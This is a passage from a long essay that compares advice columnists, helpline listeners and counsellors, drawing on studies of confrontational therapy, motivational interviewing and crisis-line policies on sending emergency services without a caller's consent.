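> Dear Ruth, being called a snake in front of your whole family must have been horrible, and three weeks is a long time to hear nothing from your sister. You asked me how to get Nina to apologise, but I think you should apologise first. You may be right that your parents deserved to know, since they were paying the rent. But you had promised not to tell them, and you don't say that you warned Nina or gave her a last chance to tell them herself. I'm guessing you didn't. In that case she found out from them, at what was probably already a bad time, that the one person she'd trusted had told them. I would send her a short message saying, "I promised you I wouldn't tell them and then I did. I'm sorry. I should have come to you first." I would leave out the rent and the snake. She may not answer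 for a while, and I wouldn't chase her. If you did warn her, you have less to be sorry for, but I would still write first, because you are the one who wants to be on speaking terms again.

The columnist validates Ruth's distress in his first sentence, in words that a Samaritans volunteer would probably avoid. He then rejects her framing, speaks for Nina and tells Ruth what to do. Ruth could have shrugged off the volunteer's question about her promise, but here she has to deal with knowing that a stranger with no stake in the family thinks she was wrong.

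She also has something to send. Ruth may have been unable to see past the insult, but a reader with some distance can often see quickly that she and Nina are each waiting for the other to apologise. In Welldoing's *Agony aunt Annalisa Barbieri*, the columnist similarly thinks the point of advice is to hear a view you hadn't thought of, since otherwise you learn nothing new.

But the reply rests on a guess that Ruth never warned Nina. Ruth may have pleaded with her for weeks and left that out because she thought it obvious. The caveat in the last paragraph limits the damage, though a reader who has just been told off may not take it in. A volunteer would have asked Ruth and known within seconds.

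The absent person rarely gets to correct the record either. Green says that letter writers' co-workers have contacted her a few times to dispute what she printed. One said that the letter writer was alleging things that hadn't happened and that everyone in their small community knew who she was, and Green took the letter down. The others didn't want her to print their side. Green would love to publish both accounts together, but as far as she knows nobody has ever agreed to it. If Nina recognised herself in the newspaper, she would have to decide whether to continue the quarrel there.

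### When readers object

A columnist gives every answer in public, where readers can object, and some of them will know more than the columnist does. Savage told Metro Weekly (2013) that about half his mail came from people telling him he was right or wrong. A helpline volunteer may have a supervisor, but nobody outside the service hears what she said.

Landers routinely admitted mistakes, sentencing herself in print to "40 lashes with a wet noodle". The Los Angeles Times' *Advise and Conquer* describes how she advised a woman whose grandfather had molested her as a child that there was no point in telling everyone in the family. Readers wrote to ask if Landers was crazy, and she reversed herself. In *Classic Ann Landers* she prints a letter from people who "respectfully believe you got it wrong" about herbal remedies for impotence, and who point out that such products aren't rigorously tested.

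These two corrections are improvements, but readers' letters can also show only what readers approve of. Landers said in Christianity Today's *Ann Landers Substitute Pastor* that she once advised a young bride, who was meeting her husband in Honolulu on his leave from Vietnam, to let her in-laws join them. Thousands of angry women wrote that a wife should come first, and Landers told the in-laws to stay at home. A columnist for teenagers also reversed his advice in Creators' *Readers Said That I Blew It*. He had warned a girl who had never been on a date not to ask out the student body president, because he feared that a refusal would crush her. When readers accused him of valuing looks too highly, he told her to go ahead "with gusto". The readers' answer is more generous, but neither they nor the columnist knew whether the boy would say yes.

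Columnists haven't always invited so much argument. Kanervo, Jones and White, in *One Hundred Years of Advice*, compared Dorothy Dix's columns from the 1940s with Dear Abby's from the early 1990s. Both told women to stay away from married men, and both usually told couples already having trouble to postpone the wedding or break up. They seemed to disagree about marrying someone from a different background. Dix told two servicemen that the safest choice was a girl from home who shared their tastes and knew their "own way of cooking". Abby printed a thank-you note from a couple who had met through her letter-writing campaign for troops overseas. Kanervo and colleagues infer from the note that she approved of such romances, which is plausible, but the note isn't Abby's own advice on the question.

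Dix sounded more authoritative than Abby, and readers were less likely to challenge her. Abby often gave her opinion and then opened the column to debate. Kanervo and colleagues think this was partly because Dix's readers were younger and wanted guidance, whereas many of Abby's were older and had their own advice to give. However, the comparison covers only a few weeks of each column, and columnists choose which letters to print, so Dix may have received plenty of objections that she didn't publish.

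Readers also criticise letter writers, not just the columnist. Peepas noticed that some commenters on other advice sites asked people who were being sexually harassed at work whether they had done something to encourage it. She wrote rules for her own site and deleted comments that broke them. A letter writer can ignore one columnist more easily than several hundred strangers who agree with the columnist.

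### Entertainment and the choice of letters

Columnists are open about needing to entertain. Several told the Columbia Journalism Review that their job was first to entertain and second to help. Perry says that an agony aunt is above all providing copy for a magazine. Lavery admitted to Culver that he struggled to balance the pleasure of telling someone off with the work of helping them.

This gives columnists a reason to be blunt that has nothing to do with helping the letter writer. Landers thought her humour made stern counsel acceptable, and it probably did for most of the estimated 54 million people who read her each day, but the person she was joking about may have felt differently. Length also matters. Coady's word limit started at 350 and shrank until she felt she could only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and she gave up the column.

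Green's defence is that even if a letter writer turns out to be "entirely delusional", the answer will be useful to other people in similar situations. McConnachie says that when he tells a woman her boyfriend's behaviour isn't acceptable, he is also telling the just over a million men who read Metro. Reaching other readers is a respectable reason for writing a column, but it doesn't show that bluntness helps the letter writer. It could even justify an answer that does her no good, provided enough other people learn from it.

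A large audience can also make a columnist less frank. In 1970 Landers told Christianity Today about letters from Catholics who stayed in terrible marriages because of the church, often with alcoholism and brutality at home. She always recommended counselling, "although in my heart" she felt the woman would be better off leaving with the children. Lavery's argument assumes that a columnist with no relationship to protect will say what she thinks, but Landers had one with her readers and with the 1,200 newspapers that eventually carried her.

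Readers see only the letters that columnists or their editors choose. Hax said she kept reading until she was provoked by someone "particularly angry, bright, funny" or with an interesting outlook. Yoffe never ran letters about broken hearts, because the answer was always to move on, which she found boring. Many of the hundred letters waiting for her after a holiday came from people whose lives were in meltdown and who needed social services, and she mostly didn't use those either. At Metro, an editor picks one letter a week for the columnists to answer.

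A person who learned about advice only from columns would therefore think that help-seekers are more often amusing, articulate and in the wrong than they are. Columnists see all their mail, but they mostly practise on the letters they pick, which makes their testimony a weaker guide for a helper who must respond to everyone, including people in meltdown. Some columnists also reply privately. Landers said in 1970 that every letter with a name and address got a personal reply, with help from eleven secretaries, and Yoffe wrote privately to people with bad childhoods or mentally ill parents. Those replies might be a better model for one-to-one conversations, but hardly anyone has seen them.

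### What happened to the letter writers

No study appears to have followed letter writers to find out whether they took the advice or were better off for it. Dibner studied what people wrote, and Kanervo and colleagues studied what columnists printed. In the experiments that compare columnists' answers with chatbots', participants only rated the advice.

Some readers say that a columnist's advice helped them a great deal. In The Nation's *A Thank You Note*, the columnist Liza Featherstone recalls a desperate, unemployed man who said her answer had talked him out of armed terrorism, and a woman who used another answer to get her trans daughter back onto a girls' soccer team. In *Ann's had impact*, Landers marked her 29th anniversary by printing letters from readers she had helped, including a Texas reader who said her list of cancer warning signs had saved their life. But Landers had asked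 for letters from people who had benefited from her advice. Letters collected this way can show that a column sometimes does a great deal of good, but not how often it does so or how many readers it harmed.

Bad advice also occasionally comes to light. One woman wrote back to Love Letters, a relationship column at Boston.com, to say she was glad she had stayed with the boyfriend the columnist had told her to leave. The columnist conceded that her advice had been wrong. The letter writer was protected by her freedom to ignore it, which is the freedom Lavery describes.

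Some readers do take a columnist's words to heart. In 1975 a reader thanked Landers for a question she often asked unhappy wives, whether their lives would be better or worse without their husbands. The reader said she "couldn't get those words out of my mind", and she eventually filed for divorce. A woman who left a good husband over the same question would have had less reason to write in, and might never have known she had made a mistake.

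## The case for listening first and challenging later

The Samaritans volunteer only asked Ruth how she felt about her broken promise. The columnist told her to apologise, but didn't know whether she had warned Nina. Counsellors who work in stages would do some of both, listening first and challenging later. They think Ruth can use a challenge only once she feels the helper understands her, because until then she will be busy defending herself.

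### Earning the right to challenge

The American psychologist Clara Hill divides helping into three stages, exploration, insight and action. According to the UW–Madison Libraries entry for her demonstration of the model, each stage comes from a different school of therapy. In the exploration stage, which comes from Rogers's client-centred theory, the helper draws out the person's thoughts and feelings. The psychodynamic insight stage helps the person understand the reasons for those thoughts and feelings. In the behavioural action stage, the two work on changes the person wants to make.

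Hill puts challenge at the start of the insight stage. Chui, Hill and colleagues (2014), in *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Challenges*, define it as pointing out unhelpful thoughts, discrepancies or contradictions that clients don't see, or can't or won't change. The helper puts two things the client has said or done next to each other and asks the client to look at both, which is narrower than telling the client they are wrong. Listening first is therefore practical as well as kind, because the helper can't point out a contradiction until she has heard both halves of it. Ruth's letter contains only a few sentences about what happened, so a helper doesn't have much to compare.

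Gerard Egan, whose textbook *The Skilled Helper* first appeared in the 1970s, taught that a helper must earn the right to challenge by making the effort to understand the person and by being open to challenge herself. Egan didn't follow Rogers strictly. He told Sugarman, in an interview about his model, that he might move from free-form counselling into guidance with any client.

Beginners find it hard to move from listening to challenging. Chui and colleagues followed 103 psychology undergraduates through a course on Hill's model and asked them, at three points in the semester, to write a challenge in response to a short invented case. Two judges scored each reply from 0 to 2 without knowing when in the course it had been written. The average rose from 0.85 at the start to 1.21 after several weeks of training in listening, and to 1.77 after the students had practised challenging. Their challenges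 had already improved before they were taught how to challenge. That fits the idea that good challenges come from good listening, but the study had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the exercise a second time.

The scores also measure how a challenge looks on paper. In one case, a student was devastated when a boyfriend ended the relationship, although the student had been planning to end it soon. The reply "you should have been prepared for life without him" scored 0. The example of a top score was "Your actions seem to be contradicting your thoughts", while a reply asking whether the student would have felt the same if the student had ended the relationship got only 1. Many people would probably find the question easier to take than the statement. Hill and her co-authors acknowledge that they have minimal evidence about how well insight-stage skills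 can be taught, and much more about listening skills.

The exploration stage seems to do part of what Hill intends. In *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage*, Goates-Jones (2004) found that clients were more likely to talk about their inner experience after a therapist asked an open question about feelings or reflected a feeling back.

### Synanon

Much of the case for listening first comes from helpers who challenged first. In January 1958 Charles Dederich, who had been sober in Alcoholics Anonymous for less than a year, began hosting a weekly discussion for alcoholics in Ocean Park, California. At Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, members answered one person's story with a similar story of their own and didn't criticise each other. Dederich's meetings were loud and profane, and people attacked whatever they thought was pretence. By September he had fallen out with the local groups,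 and he and his followers left to form Synanon, a community in which former addicts lived together and ran everything themselves.

*The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) describes life there. In the "Game", members of a leaderless group shouted at, mocked and accused one another, and anyone could repeat what they had heard outside the group. Some versions lasted for days. In a "haircut", senior members harshly criticised a newcomer and told him how to improve his attitude. A member who misbehaved might have to wear a nappy, or a sign asking people to help him grow up.

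The psychiatrist Harry Tiebout had supplied a theory for this approach in the 1940s and 1950s, arguing that alcoholics could not see themselves accurately because denial and blaming others protected their self-esteem. If that is right, listening only helps drinkers rehearse their excuses, and somebody has to break through the denial. In 1983 The Wall Street Journal described a company doctor who told an executive to shut up because "Alcoholics are liars, so we don't want to hear what you have to say". William Miller, the psychologist who later developed motivational interviewing, told White (2012) that people in the field regarded such treatment of alcoholics as "the only language they can understand".

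By the mid-1970s more than 500 American treatment programmes had modelled themselves on Synanon. Its methods also reached clinics with a gentler tradition, such as Hazelden in Minnesota. From 1967 Hazelden put some patients on a "hot seat" in the middle of a group, and the other patients assessed them against a list of 23 traits, 22 of them defects. Staff began to have doubts in the late 1970s. They added good qualities to the list, moved the chair back into the circle and renamed it the "love seat". In 1985 Hazelden said publicly that its old counselling sessions had been dehumanising.

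A defender of Synanon could argue that its members had earned the right to challenge each other more than most counsellors have. They shared a history, they had joined voluntarily, and anyone who attacked another member could expect to be attacked in turn. White and Miller say the support was as intense as the confrontation. When clinics borrowed the Game, paid counsellors confronted patients who were not allowed to confront them, and sometimes a court had ordered the patient to attend. David Deitch, a leader of the movement who became one of its critics, said that what survived in these places was little more than a "verbal fistfight". White and Miller cite no trial of Synanon itself, so it may have worked for some of the people who stayed. The clinics' versions are easier to judge because researchers tested many of them.

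### Encounter groups and the people they harmed

In the 1960s people with no addiction also began paying to join encounter groups, in which strangers told each other exactly what they thought. These descended from the training groups that the psychologist Kurt Lewin started in Connecticut in 1946. *Theory & Practice* (Yalom, 1995) explains that the training groups deliberately unsettled members' beliefs about themselves, and that members could bear this only if the group felt like a safe refuge. This is much the same principle as Egan's.

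Irvin Yalom, Morton Lieberman and Matthew Miles had studied what happens without the refuge. They recruited 209 Stanford students to spend 30 hours each in encounter groups and compared them with 69 who did not take part. Smith summarised the first results in *What Is the Effect of Being in an Encounter Group?* Six months after the groups ended, about a third of the students had benefited, a third showed no lasting effect and 19% had dropped out. The researchers classified 8% as casualties, meaning the group had done them some persistent psychological harm.

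The students' results depended heavily on who led the group. The researchers sorted leaders by behaviour, because labels such as "Gestalt" were a poor guide to what leaders actually did. The "energisers", who included both of the Synanon leaders, were dominating and demanding. The "providers" were caring and paid attention to individuals. In the energisers' groups 17% of students became casualties, compared with 3% in the providers' groups. Energisers' students also tended to lose self-esteem and like other people less, while providers' students tended to gain self-esteem and like others more. A survey on the last day would still have made the energisers look best, because their students were the most enthusiastic when the groups ended. Six months later, a third of those students had changed their minds.

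Smith thought the overall casualty rate was less alarming than it looked. The researchers interviewed group members to find casualties, but among the students outside the groups they counted only those who entered therapy, which gave 3%. By that measure, 7 of the 209 group members were casualties, also 3%. Kurzweil (1973) objected that the students took part for course credit, so they may have differed from people who sought out an encounter group. Neither criticism removes the gap between energisers and providers, because the researchers judged both the same way.

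White and Miller cite this study as evidence against aggressive, confrontational leaders, but its evidence on gentle leaders is mixed. Smith says no severe casualties occurred where leaders showed warmth, yet he also reports that energisers "emanated warmth", and severe casualties did occur in their groups. Apparently a warm helper can still do harm if she controls people and keeps pushing. Saying very little wasn't safe either, since severe casualties also occurred in groups whose leaders hardly spoke.

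### Problem drinkers and their counsellors

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) ran a more direct test in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They offered a two-session "checkup" to 42 problem drinkers, 18 women and 24 men, and randomly assigned them to a confrontational counselling style, a client-centred style or a waiting list. The same counsellors delivered both styles, so any difference between the styles couldn't be put down to some counsellors being kinder than others. The researchers also coded audiotapes of the sessions to check what the counsellors had done.

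Clients who had the checkup straight away cut their drinking significantly more than those who were still waiting. The client-centred group reduced its drinking by 69% and the confrontational group by 41%, but the groups were so small that this difference could have been chance. On the tapes, clients resisted more when the counsellor was confrontational, and those who resisted more did worse a year later. The more often a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client tended to be drinking at one year. The correlation was 0.65, which is strong by the standards of counselling research.

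The correlation may not mean that confrontation led to more drinking. Counsellors may have confronted the drinkers who were already arguing with them, or those with the most serious problems, who would have drunk more a year later whatever anyone said. Only a comparison of the randomly assigned styles could rule this out, and drinking did not differ significantly between them. The extra resistance is better evidence, because counsellors were assigned a style before the clients resisted.

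White and Miller reviewed four decades of trials, including this small one, and found none in which confrontational counselling clearly worked. In a Norwegian clinic, 46 patients did no better when an intensive encounter group was added to their treatment. Among 100 Canadian offenders with drug or alcohol problems, eight weeks of confrontational group therapy made no difference overall, but those with low self-esteem reoffended more. Of 137 older patients at a veterans' hospital in Dallas, those in a programme with empathic staff were more than twice as likely to be abstinent after a year as those in a programme that confronted them with past failures.

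Confrontation by relatives also had disappointing results. In an "intervention", the family surprises the drinker with a meeting where each person describes the harm the drinking has done. A trial with 130 relatives and friends compared training for such a meeting with a behavioural programme and with encouragement to attend Al-Anon, a mutual-help organisation for drinkers' families. The behavioural programme got 64% of the drinkers into treatment, roughly three times the rate of either alternative. The intervention failed partly because about 70% of those who trained for the meeting couldn't face it and never held it.

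Miller co-wrote this review and developed the main rival to confrontation, so he had a stake in its conclusion. Many of the trials he and White describe also found confrontation useless rather than harmful. Together the trials are still persuasive, because so many of the researchers had expected confrontation to work. But they compare a harsh style with a gentle one, or with ordinary care. None tests whether the same challenge does more good late in a conversation than early. The trials are therefore strong evidence against shouting at people, but much weaker evidence against the columnist's approach of telling Ruth, quite kindly and at once, that she should apologise first.

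### Why people argue back

Anyone who feels accused tends to defend themselves. White and Miller think this explains why counsellors believed for so long that addicts were all in denial. The counsellor accused the patient, the patient denied it, and the counsellor took the denial as a symptom that called for more confrontation. Research found no set of defences typical of alcoholics. In one clinical sample, patients who showed more denial stayed in treatment longer and did better. In another study, counsellors raised and lowered the same client's resistance within one session by switching between confronting and listening.

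Pressure is especially likely to backfire with someone who is undecided. Suppose Ruth half thinks she should apologise and half thinks Nina should. If a helper argues for the apology, Ruth will argue against it, saying that her parents were paying the rent, that somebody had to tell them, and that Nina was cruel. Because the helper has made her rehearse her best reasons for doing nothing, she may leave more convinced of them, and the helper may conclude that she is stubborn.

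Making people feel worse about themselves doesn't reliably help. Mothers Against Drunk Driving ran panels at which bereaved relatives described their losses to convicted drivers, and judges agreed to assign offenders to them at random. Most of those who attended left feeling ashamed and guilty, but first offenders were no less likely to reoffend than those who hadn't attended. Among people with more than one previous offence, those who attended reoffended more often.

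### Motivational interviewing

William Miller developed his alternative from notes on how he responded to clients, which turned out to differ from the behaviour therapy he was lecturing on. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes the result as a generally empathic style in which the counsellor draws out and strengthens the client's own reasons for changing. When the client gives reasons for staying the same, she treats them as the other side of his ambivalence and responds with empathy.

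*Motivational Interviewing*, a summary by NREPP, an American registry of treatment programmes, lists the method's main steps. They might go like this with Ruth.

1. The counsellor asks an open question about Ruth's own reasons for wanting things to change. "What would be different if you and Nina were talking again?" Ruth says that she misses her, and that she hates being someone her sister can't trust.
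2. The counsellor picks out the part of the answer that points towards change. "It matters to you that she can trust you."
3. She asks Ruth to look at the gap between that goal and what she is doing. "How does waiting for Nina to apologise fit with wanting her to trust you?"
4. Ruth objects that Nina called her a snake and should go first. The counsellor doesn't argue. She takes the objection as a sign that she has gone too fast, and says, "It would feel unfair to apologise while that's still hanging there."
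5. Before offering a suggestion, she asks permission. "Would it help to hear how other people have started a message like this?"
6. She asks what has helped Ruth to make up with Nina in the past, which may remind her that she can do it, and they agree on a step that Ruth is willing to take.

The third step is the challenge, which can be hard to hear. White and Miller report that counsellors who watched demonstrations sometimes called the method very confrontational. White and Miller came to agree in a sense, and now say that confrontation should be the goal, meaning that people come face to face with their situation. A counsellor is unlikely to achieve this by being aggressive, they say.

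A Samaritans volunteer would object that this counsellor has already decided where Ruth should end up, because she repeats Ruth's reasons for apologising but not her reasons for waiting. Steering is easier to justify with drinkers, because most people who come for a drinking checkup have some wish to drink less, and researchers can measure whether they do. White and Miller cite many randomised trials that support the method for alcohol and drug problems. But nobody has established that Ruth ought to apologise. A counsellor who uses the method on a family quarrel should at least be ready to draw out both sides and let Ruth decide which one counts as change.

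Other therapists do argue, and still keep the relationship going. Guxholli, Voutilainen and Peräkylä (2021), in *Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance*, analysed eighteen sessions of psychoanalytic therapy turn by turn. When a disagreement dragged on, the therapist would briefly ease the tension with a collaborative move, then continue to pursue the point. A strict listener, who drops an idea when the caller says no, would regard this as steering. It may be acceptable in therapy, where the patient has agreed to be questioned and comes back next week. However, the sessions involved only two therapist-patient pairs, and the study examined how the talk worked, not whether the patients got better.

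### Connection first, then practical help

Helpline callers also describe a preferred order. *Put your personality into the call* (Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2024) reports what sixteen Australian men aged 19 to 71 said about helplines they had used. They first wanted to feel that they had reached a person, and some complained of scripts and secrecy, much as Samaritans' callers had in the Nottingham survey. Phil, 71, said the volunteer sounded as though he was taking a grocery order. Henry asked for the counsellor's name but wasn't given it, and he stayed anxious for the rest of the call.

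Once they felt connected, many of the men wanted something practical. "Listening is great, but what's after listening", said Yuan. Andrew had been in no state to make decisions and needed someone thinking clearly to tell him which route to take. Joe thought some men would need a list of prompts, such as work, money or a relationship, before they could say what was wrong. A man who has never talked about his troubles may find "How are you feeling?" too broad to answer.

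Joe also described a counsellor who skipped the first stage. When he mentioned suicidal thoughts, the counsellor recommended an ambulance without exploring what lay behind them. Joe compared this to arriving at an emergency room where nobody asks where the pain is.

These interviews support listening before practical help, but they say little about challenge. Andrew wanted directions, and nobody in the study asked to hear that he was in the wrong. The men had also volunteered through university newsletters and social media to discuss their feelings with a researcher on Zoom, so they were probably more talkative than most male callers. Listening first and then offering practical help doesn't suit everyone, either. Trail and colleagues mention earlier research in which counsellors kept offering solutions to men who had said they only wanted to talk. Li suggested that the counsellor ask whether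 the caller wants to be listened to or wants a solution. That would prevent a good deal of frustration, though Ruth would presumably ask for a solution, having already decided that Nina should apologise.

### A staged reply to Ruth

A helper who followed this approach by email would need at least two messages. The first might be short.

> Dear Ruth,
>
> It sounds as if you're missing your sister, and being shouted at in front of everyone can't have made it easier. I have some thoughts about the apology, but I'd like to understand what happened first. Did you and Nina talk about your parents between March and June? How did you come to tell them when you did?

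Suppose Ruth answers that she twice asked Nina to tell their parents, and Nina kept saying she would do it after the summer. Then their father mentioned that he had taken on extra shifts to cover the rent, and Ruth told him that evening. She adds that Nina used to ring her first about everything, and she can't stand the thought of being the sister nobody tells things to. The helper can now write this reply.

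> Thank you, that makes it much clearer. You'd asked her twice, and then you found out your dad was working extra shifts for a course she had already left. I can see why you felt you couldn't keep it to yourself another night. You say you want to be the person Nina rings first, and I wonder how that fits with waiting for her to apologise. The last big thing she told you got back to your parents, and she had no warning. Do you think she'd see it that way, or have I missed something? You may not feel sorry that your parents know, but is there any part of it you do feel sorry about? If there is, I'm happy to help you find the words.

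The columnist had guessed that Ruth never warned Nina, and was half wrong. The helper found this out before she said anything critical, so she challenges Ruth only on the one evening that Ruth will find hard to defend. The helper uses Ruth's own wish as the reason to think again. She also separates being sorry for how Ruth did it from being sorry that she did it, which gives Ruth something honest to say to Nina.

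But the helper still hasn't told Ruth plainly what she thinks. In her first message she said she had some thoughts about the apology, and in her second she turned them into questions. Ruth may find this considerate, or she may wish the helper would just give her opinion. If Ruth asks directly, the helper has surely earned the right by now to say, "Yes, I think you should write first."

### When "later" never comes

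The exchange took two emails and depended on Ruth answering the first. A columnist with a single reply can open with a sympathetic sentence, as Ruth's did, but readers know that "that must have been horrible" is often followed by "but", and one sentence is hardly enough to show that the columnist has understood. On the phone, the first stage can use up the whole call. Stewart, one of the men in the Australian study, felt he had begun to get somewhere when time ran out and the call ended abruptly. It left him with "a lot of raw emotions", worse off than before he rang, and he hasn't called again. It might have helped if the counsellor had told him at the start how long they had.

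Helpers can also put off a challenge indefinitely, because they have no clear sign that the person now feels understood. Trainees like the students in Chui and colleagues' study may worry about damaging the relationship or hurting the client, and 36% of the women in the study felt that being female made it harder to challenge people, often because others didn't expect it of them. A sympathetic conversation is also pleasant for both sides, and a helper who spoils it with a challenge takes a risk and won't be thanked at the time. If a helpline volunteer keeps waiting, Ruth could hang up after half an hour of warm attention, believing that the volunteer agreed with her, and message Nina to demand an apology.

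The rule may also be too strict. White and Miller mention that heavy drinkers have cut down after receiving a letter comparing their drinking with other people's, although no counsellor had spoken to them or made them feel understood. The letter gave them a fact about themselves and left them to draw the conclusion in private, so they had nobody to argue with. A columnist could do something similar by telling Ruth that people who have kept a secret for three months usually give some warning before they stop. People probably need to trust the helper more when the challenge is about their character than when it is about a fact they can check.

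The challenge should come, at the latest, when the person is about to act. If Ruth says she has written a message to the whole family about Nina's behaviour and will send it after the call, the volunteer should ask her to wait until the morning, even if they have spent only five minutes on exploration. Ruth may feel misunderstood, but that is easier to repair than the effects of a message she can't unsend.

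## The case for acting against a caller's wishes when a life is at risk

The case for overruling callers rests on the fact that suicide can't be undone, whereas Ruth can still apologise later if she ignores the volunteer and sends her angry message that night. A caller who didn't need the ambulance will probably be alive the next day and able to complain.

### What 988 counsellors must do

The American 988 line is a network of more than 200 independent centres, all of which must follow the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). Counsellors must ask everyone who gets in touch whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. Under the accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, counsellors should ask within about five minutes. If the caller has had such thoughts, the counsellor tries to find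 out how much the caller wants to die, whether they intend to act and are able to, and what might hold them back.

Stricter rules apply when an attempt has already begun, or when the counsellor judges the risk to be imminent. Risk is imminent when the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill herself very soon unless somebody acts. In either case, the counsellor works through these steps in order.

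1. Engage the caller in keeping herself safe, by listening to her story and finding out what she is willing to do.
2. Agree on the least invasive action that would be enough. She might make a safety plan, ask a friend to stay with her, accept a visit from a mobile crisis team of mental health workers, or go to hospital.
3. If she still can't or won't act for her own safety, or an attempt is in progress, send emergency services whether or not she consents.

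The third step is a last resort, but a counsellor who has tried everything else has a duty to take it, even if the caller refuses. A supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open and must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The reviewer checks whether the counsellor sought consent and asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document setting out how a person wants to be treated in a crisis. The 988 Lifeline says such reviews reinforce accountability when "an individual's right to choose is taken away".

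The network adopted its first policy of this kind in 2011, after researchers listened in on calls and found counsellors doing too little. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) describes 33 calls from that research in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services on six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, and on ten calls the counsellor did not attempt a rescue.

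### Why overrule someone who refuses?

988 Lifeline gives its reasons for intervening in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024). People are usually in two minds about dying until the very end, and someone who rings a suicide prevention line presumably has some wish to live. Severe distress also narrows people's thinking, so that they can't see other ways to relieve the pain, and drugs, alcohol or psychosis may impair their judgement further. This state may pass quickly. *Suicide Calls Guidance* (Momtazian and McCarthy, 2024), written for Britain's student Nightlines, cites interviews suggesting that two-thirds of suicide attempts follow less than an hour's thought.

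The caller's mixed feelings are a good reason to keep talking, because she may change her mind during the call. But they are weaker grounds for treating the call as consent to whatever follows, since she can want to live without wanting police at her door. The argument that distress narrows a caller's thinking is too broad. If distress alone made people unfit to decide, hardly any suicidal caller could validly refuse intervention, and asking for her agreement would be little more than a courtesy. The argument that death is irreversible is stronger, particularly when the caller has already begun an attempt or is too confused to ask for help.

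Sending help can occasionally do irreversible harm too. 988 Lifeline agrees with its critics that the value of a police response in preventing suicide is questionable. Its counsellors must learn that police carry weapons, that some encounters with people in distress end in injury or death, and that Black, Indigenous, LGBTQI+ and disabled people face particular risks. It also acknowledges that an involuntary hospital visit can leave someone traumatised, ashamed, in debt and less willing to seek help again.

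### Lines that refuse

Samaritans NYC's *24-hour crisis hotline* does not use caller ID or trace calls. Volunteers know a caller's name or address only if she gives it, and they will not send police or an ambulance without her consent. Like 988 counsellors, they ask every caller about suicide, and the two services differ only in how they act on the answer. Trans Lifeline, an American peer support line for trans people, won't ring the police or the emergency number unless the caller explicitly asks.

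Trans Lifeline objects mainly to police involvement. *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* says that police will almost certainly come even if the caller only needs an ambulance, and that most American forces don't require training in crisis support. *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* adds that a rescue can out a young trans caller to their family.

People who have dealt with police during a crisis often describe encounters as bad as Trans Lifeline fears. *Availability and consumer experience of mental health crisis services in Australia* covers four studies in which people described the police in overwhelmingly negative terms, and many said officers had forcibly restrained them. Accounts in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* were more mixed. Several participants had gone to hospital involuntarily, and they described police as ranging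 from hostile to kind and ambulance crews as mostly good. One participant, Phoenix, recalled being beaten and handcuffed, but also two officers who "treated me like a person".

Much of the harm therefore seems to depend on who is sent. Sending a mobile crisis team would address most of Trans Lifeline's objection, though a young person's family might still find out. But the Vera Institute of Justice's *Learning from grassroots responses* points out that where there are no trained civilian responders, a rescue without consent often means sending the police.

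The other objection is that the policy frightens people away or leads them to hide what they feel. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that 988 would send law enforcement and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. Centres that reported data between 2019 and 2023 sent emergency services on only about 2% of calls, and did so without consent on fewer than 1%. Even so, if the same rate held for the 15.8 million calls in KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), counsellors would have overruled callers roughly 120,000 times since July 2022. Callers also can't easily tell how a particular centre will respond. At four centres in 2007, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

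A caller who knows the policy may deny any thoughts of suicide to keep the police away, and the counsellor then has no reason to take the first step. This is the most serious objection, because the policy could cause deaths as well as prevent them. But the poll measured people's worries, so it can't show how many people hide suicidal thoughts from counsellors or never ring.

Secrecy probably makes the fear worse. In *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023), Trans Lifeline says that most crisis lines forbid counsellors to tell callers that help is on its way. According to Momtazian and McCarthy, British helplines usually ask for consent first, and at least tell the caller what they are doing. Some explain their policy as soon as a caller mentions suicide, so that she can decide whether to say where she is. Some callers will then withhold their address, but they will have less reason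 to hide how they feel.

### How Samaritans changed their promise

In 2017 Samaritans in Britain and Ireland narrowed their promise of confidentiality, despite protests from volunteers. The protests were understandable, since Samaritans had taught volunteers that decisions belong to the caller.

Samaritans now tell callers that most conversations will stay private, but that they may contact someone else if they feel a caller can't make her own decisions. This applies to all children. It can also apply to adults who don't understand the risks, can't remember the situation they are in, or lose consciousness during the call. Samaritans can act only if they can identify the person. Samaritans' *Our principles* reports that in a single year volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns with a central team, and the charity made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as the ambulance service or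 police. These totals include abuse as well as suicide and don't separate callers who agreed from those who refused, so they can't be compared with 988's dispatch rates.

When deciding whether to override a caller's wishes, Samaritans considers whether she can still make decisions, while 988 considers how soon she is likely to die. Suppose a sober, coherent adult says she will end her life tonight and refuses all help. A 988 counsellor who can't change her mind must send emergency services. A Samaritans volunteer would apparently keep listening, unless something suggested that the caller didn't understand what she was doing. If she lost consciousness, both would send help if they knew where she was. Read literally, the New York rule would let the volunteer do so only if the caller had agreed beforehand.

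The Samaritans test fits better with their principle of leaving decisions to the caller, but it is hard to apply by phone. Momtazian and McCarthy tell Nightline volunteers not to assess callers' capacity, because even health professionals struggle to. Nightlines go by location instead. A student can refuse the offer of an ambulance, but if she has given her specific location, the volunteer may treat this as "implicit consent" and call for help. Volunteers can apply this rule easily, but it is only fair if the student knows about it, because she might name her hall of residence for another reason, such as when complaining about her flatmates.

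### How often counsellors win agreement

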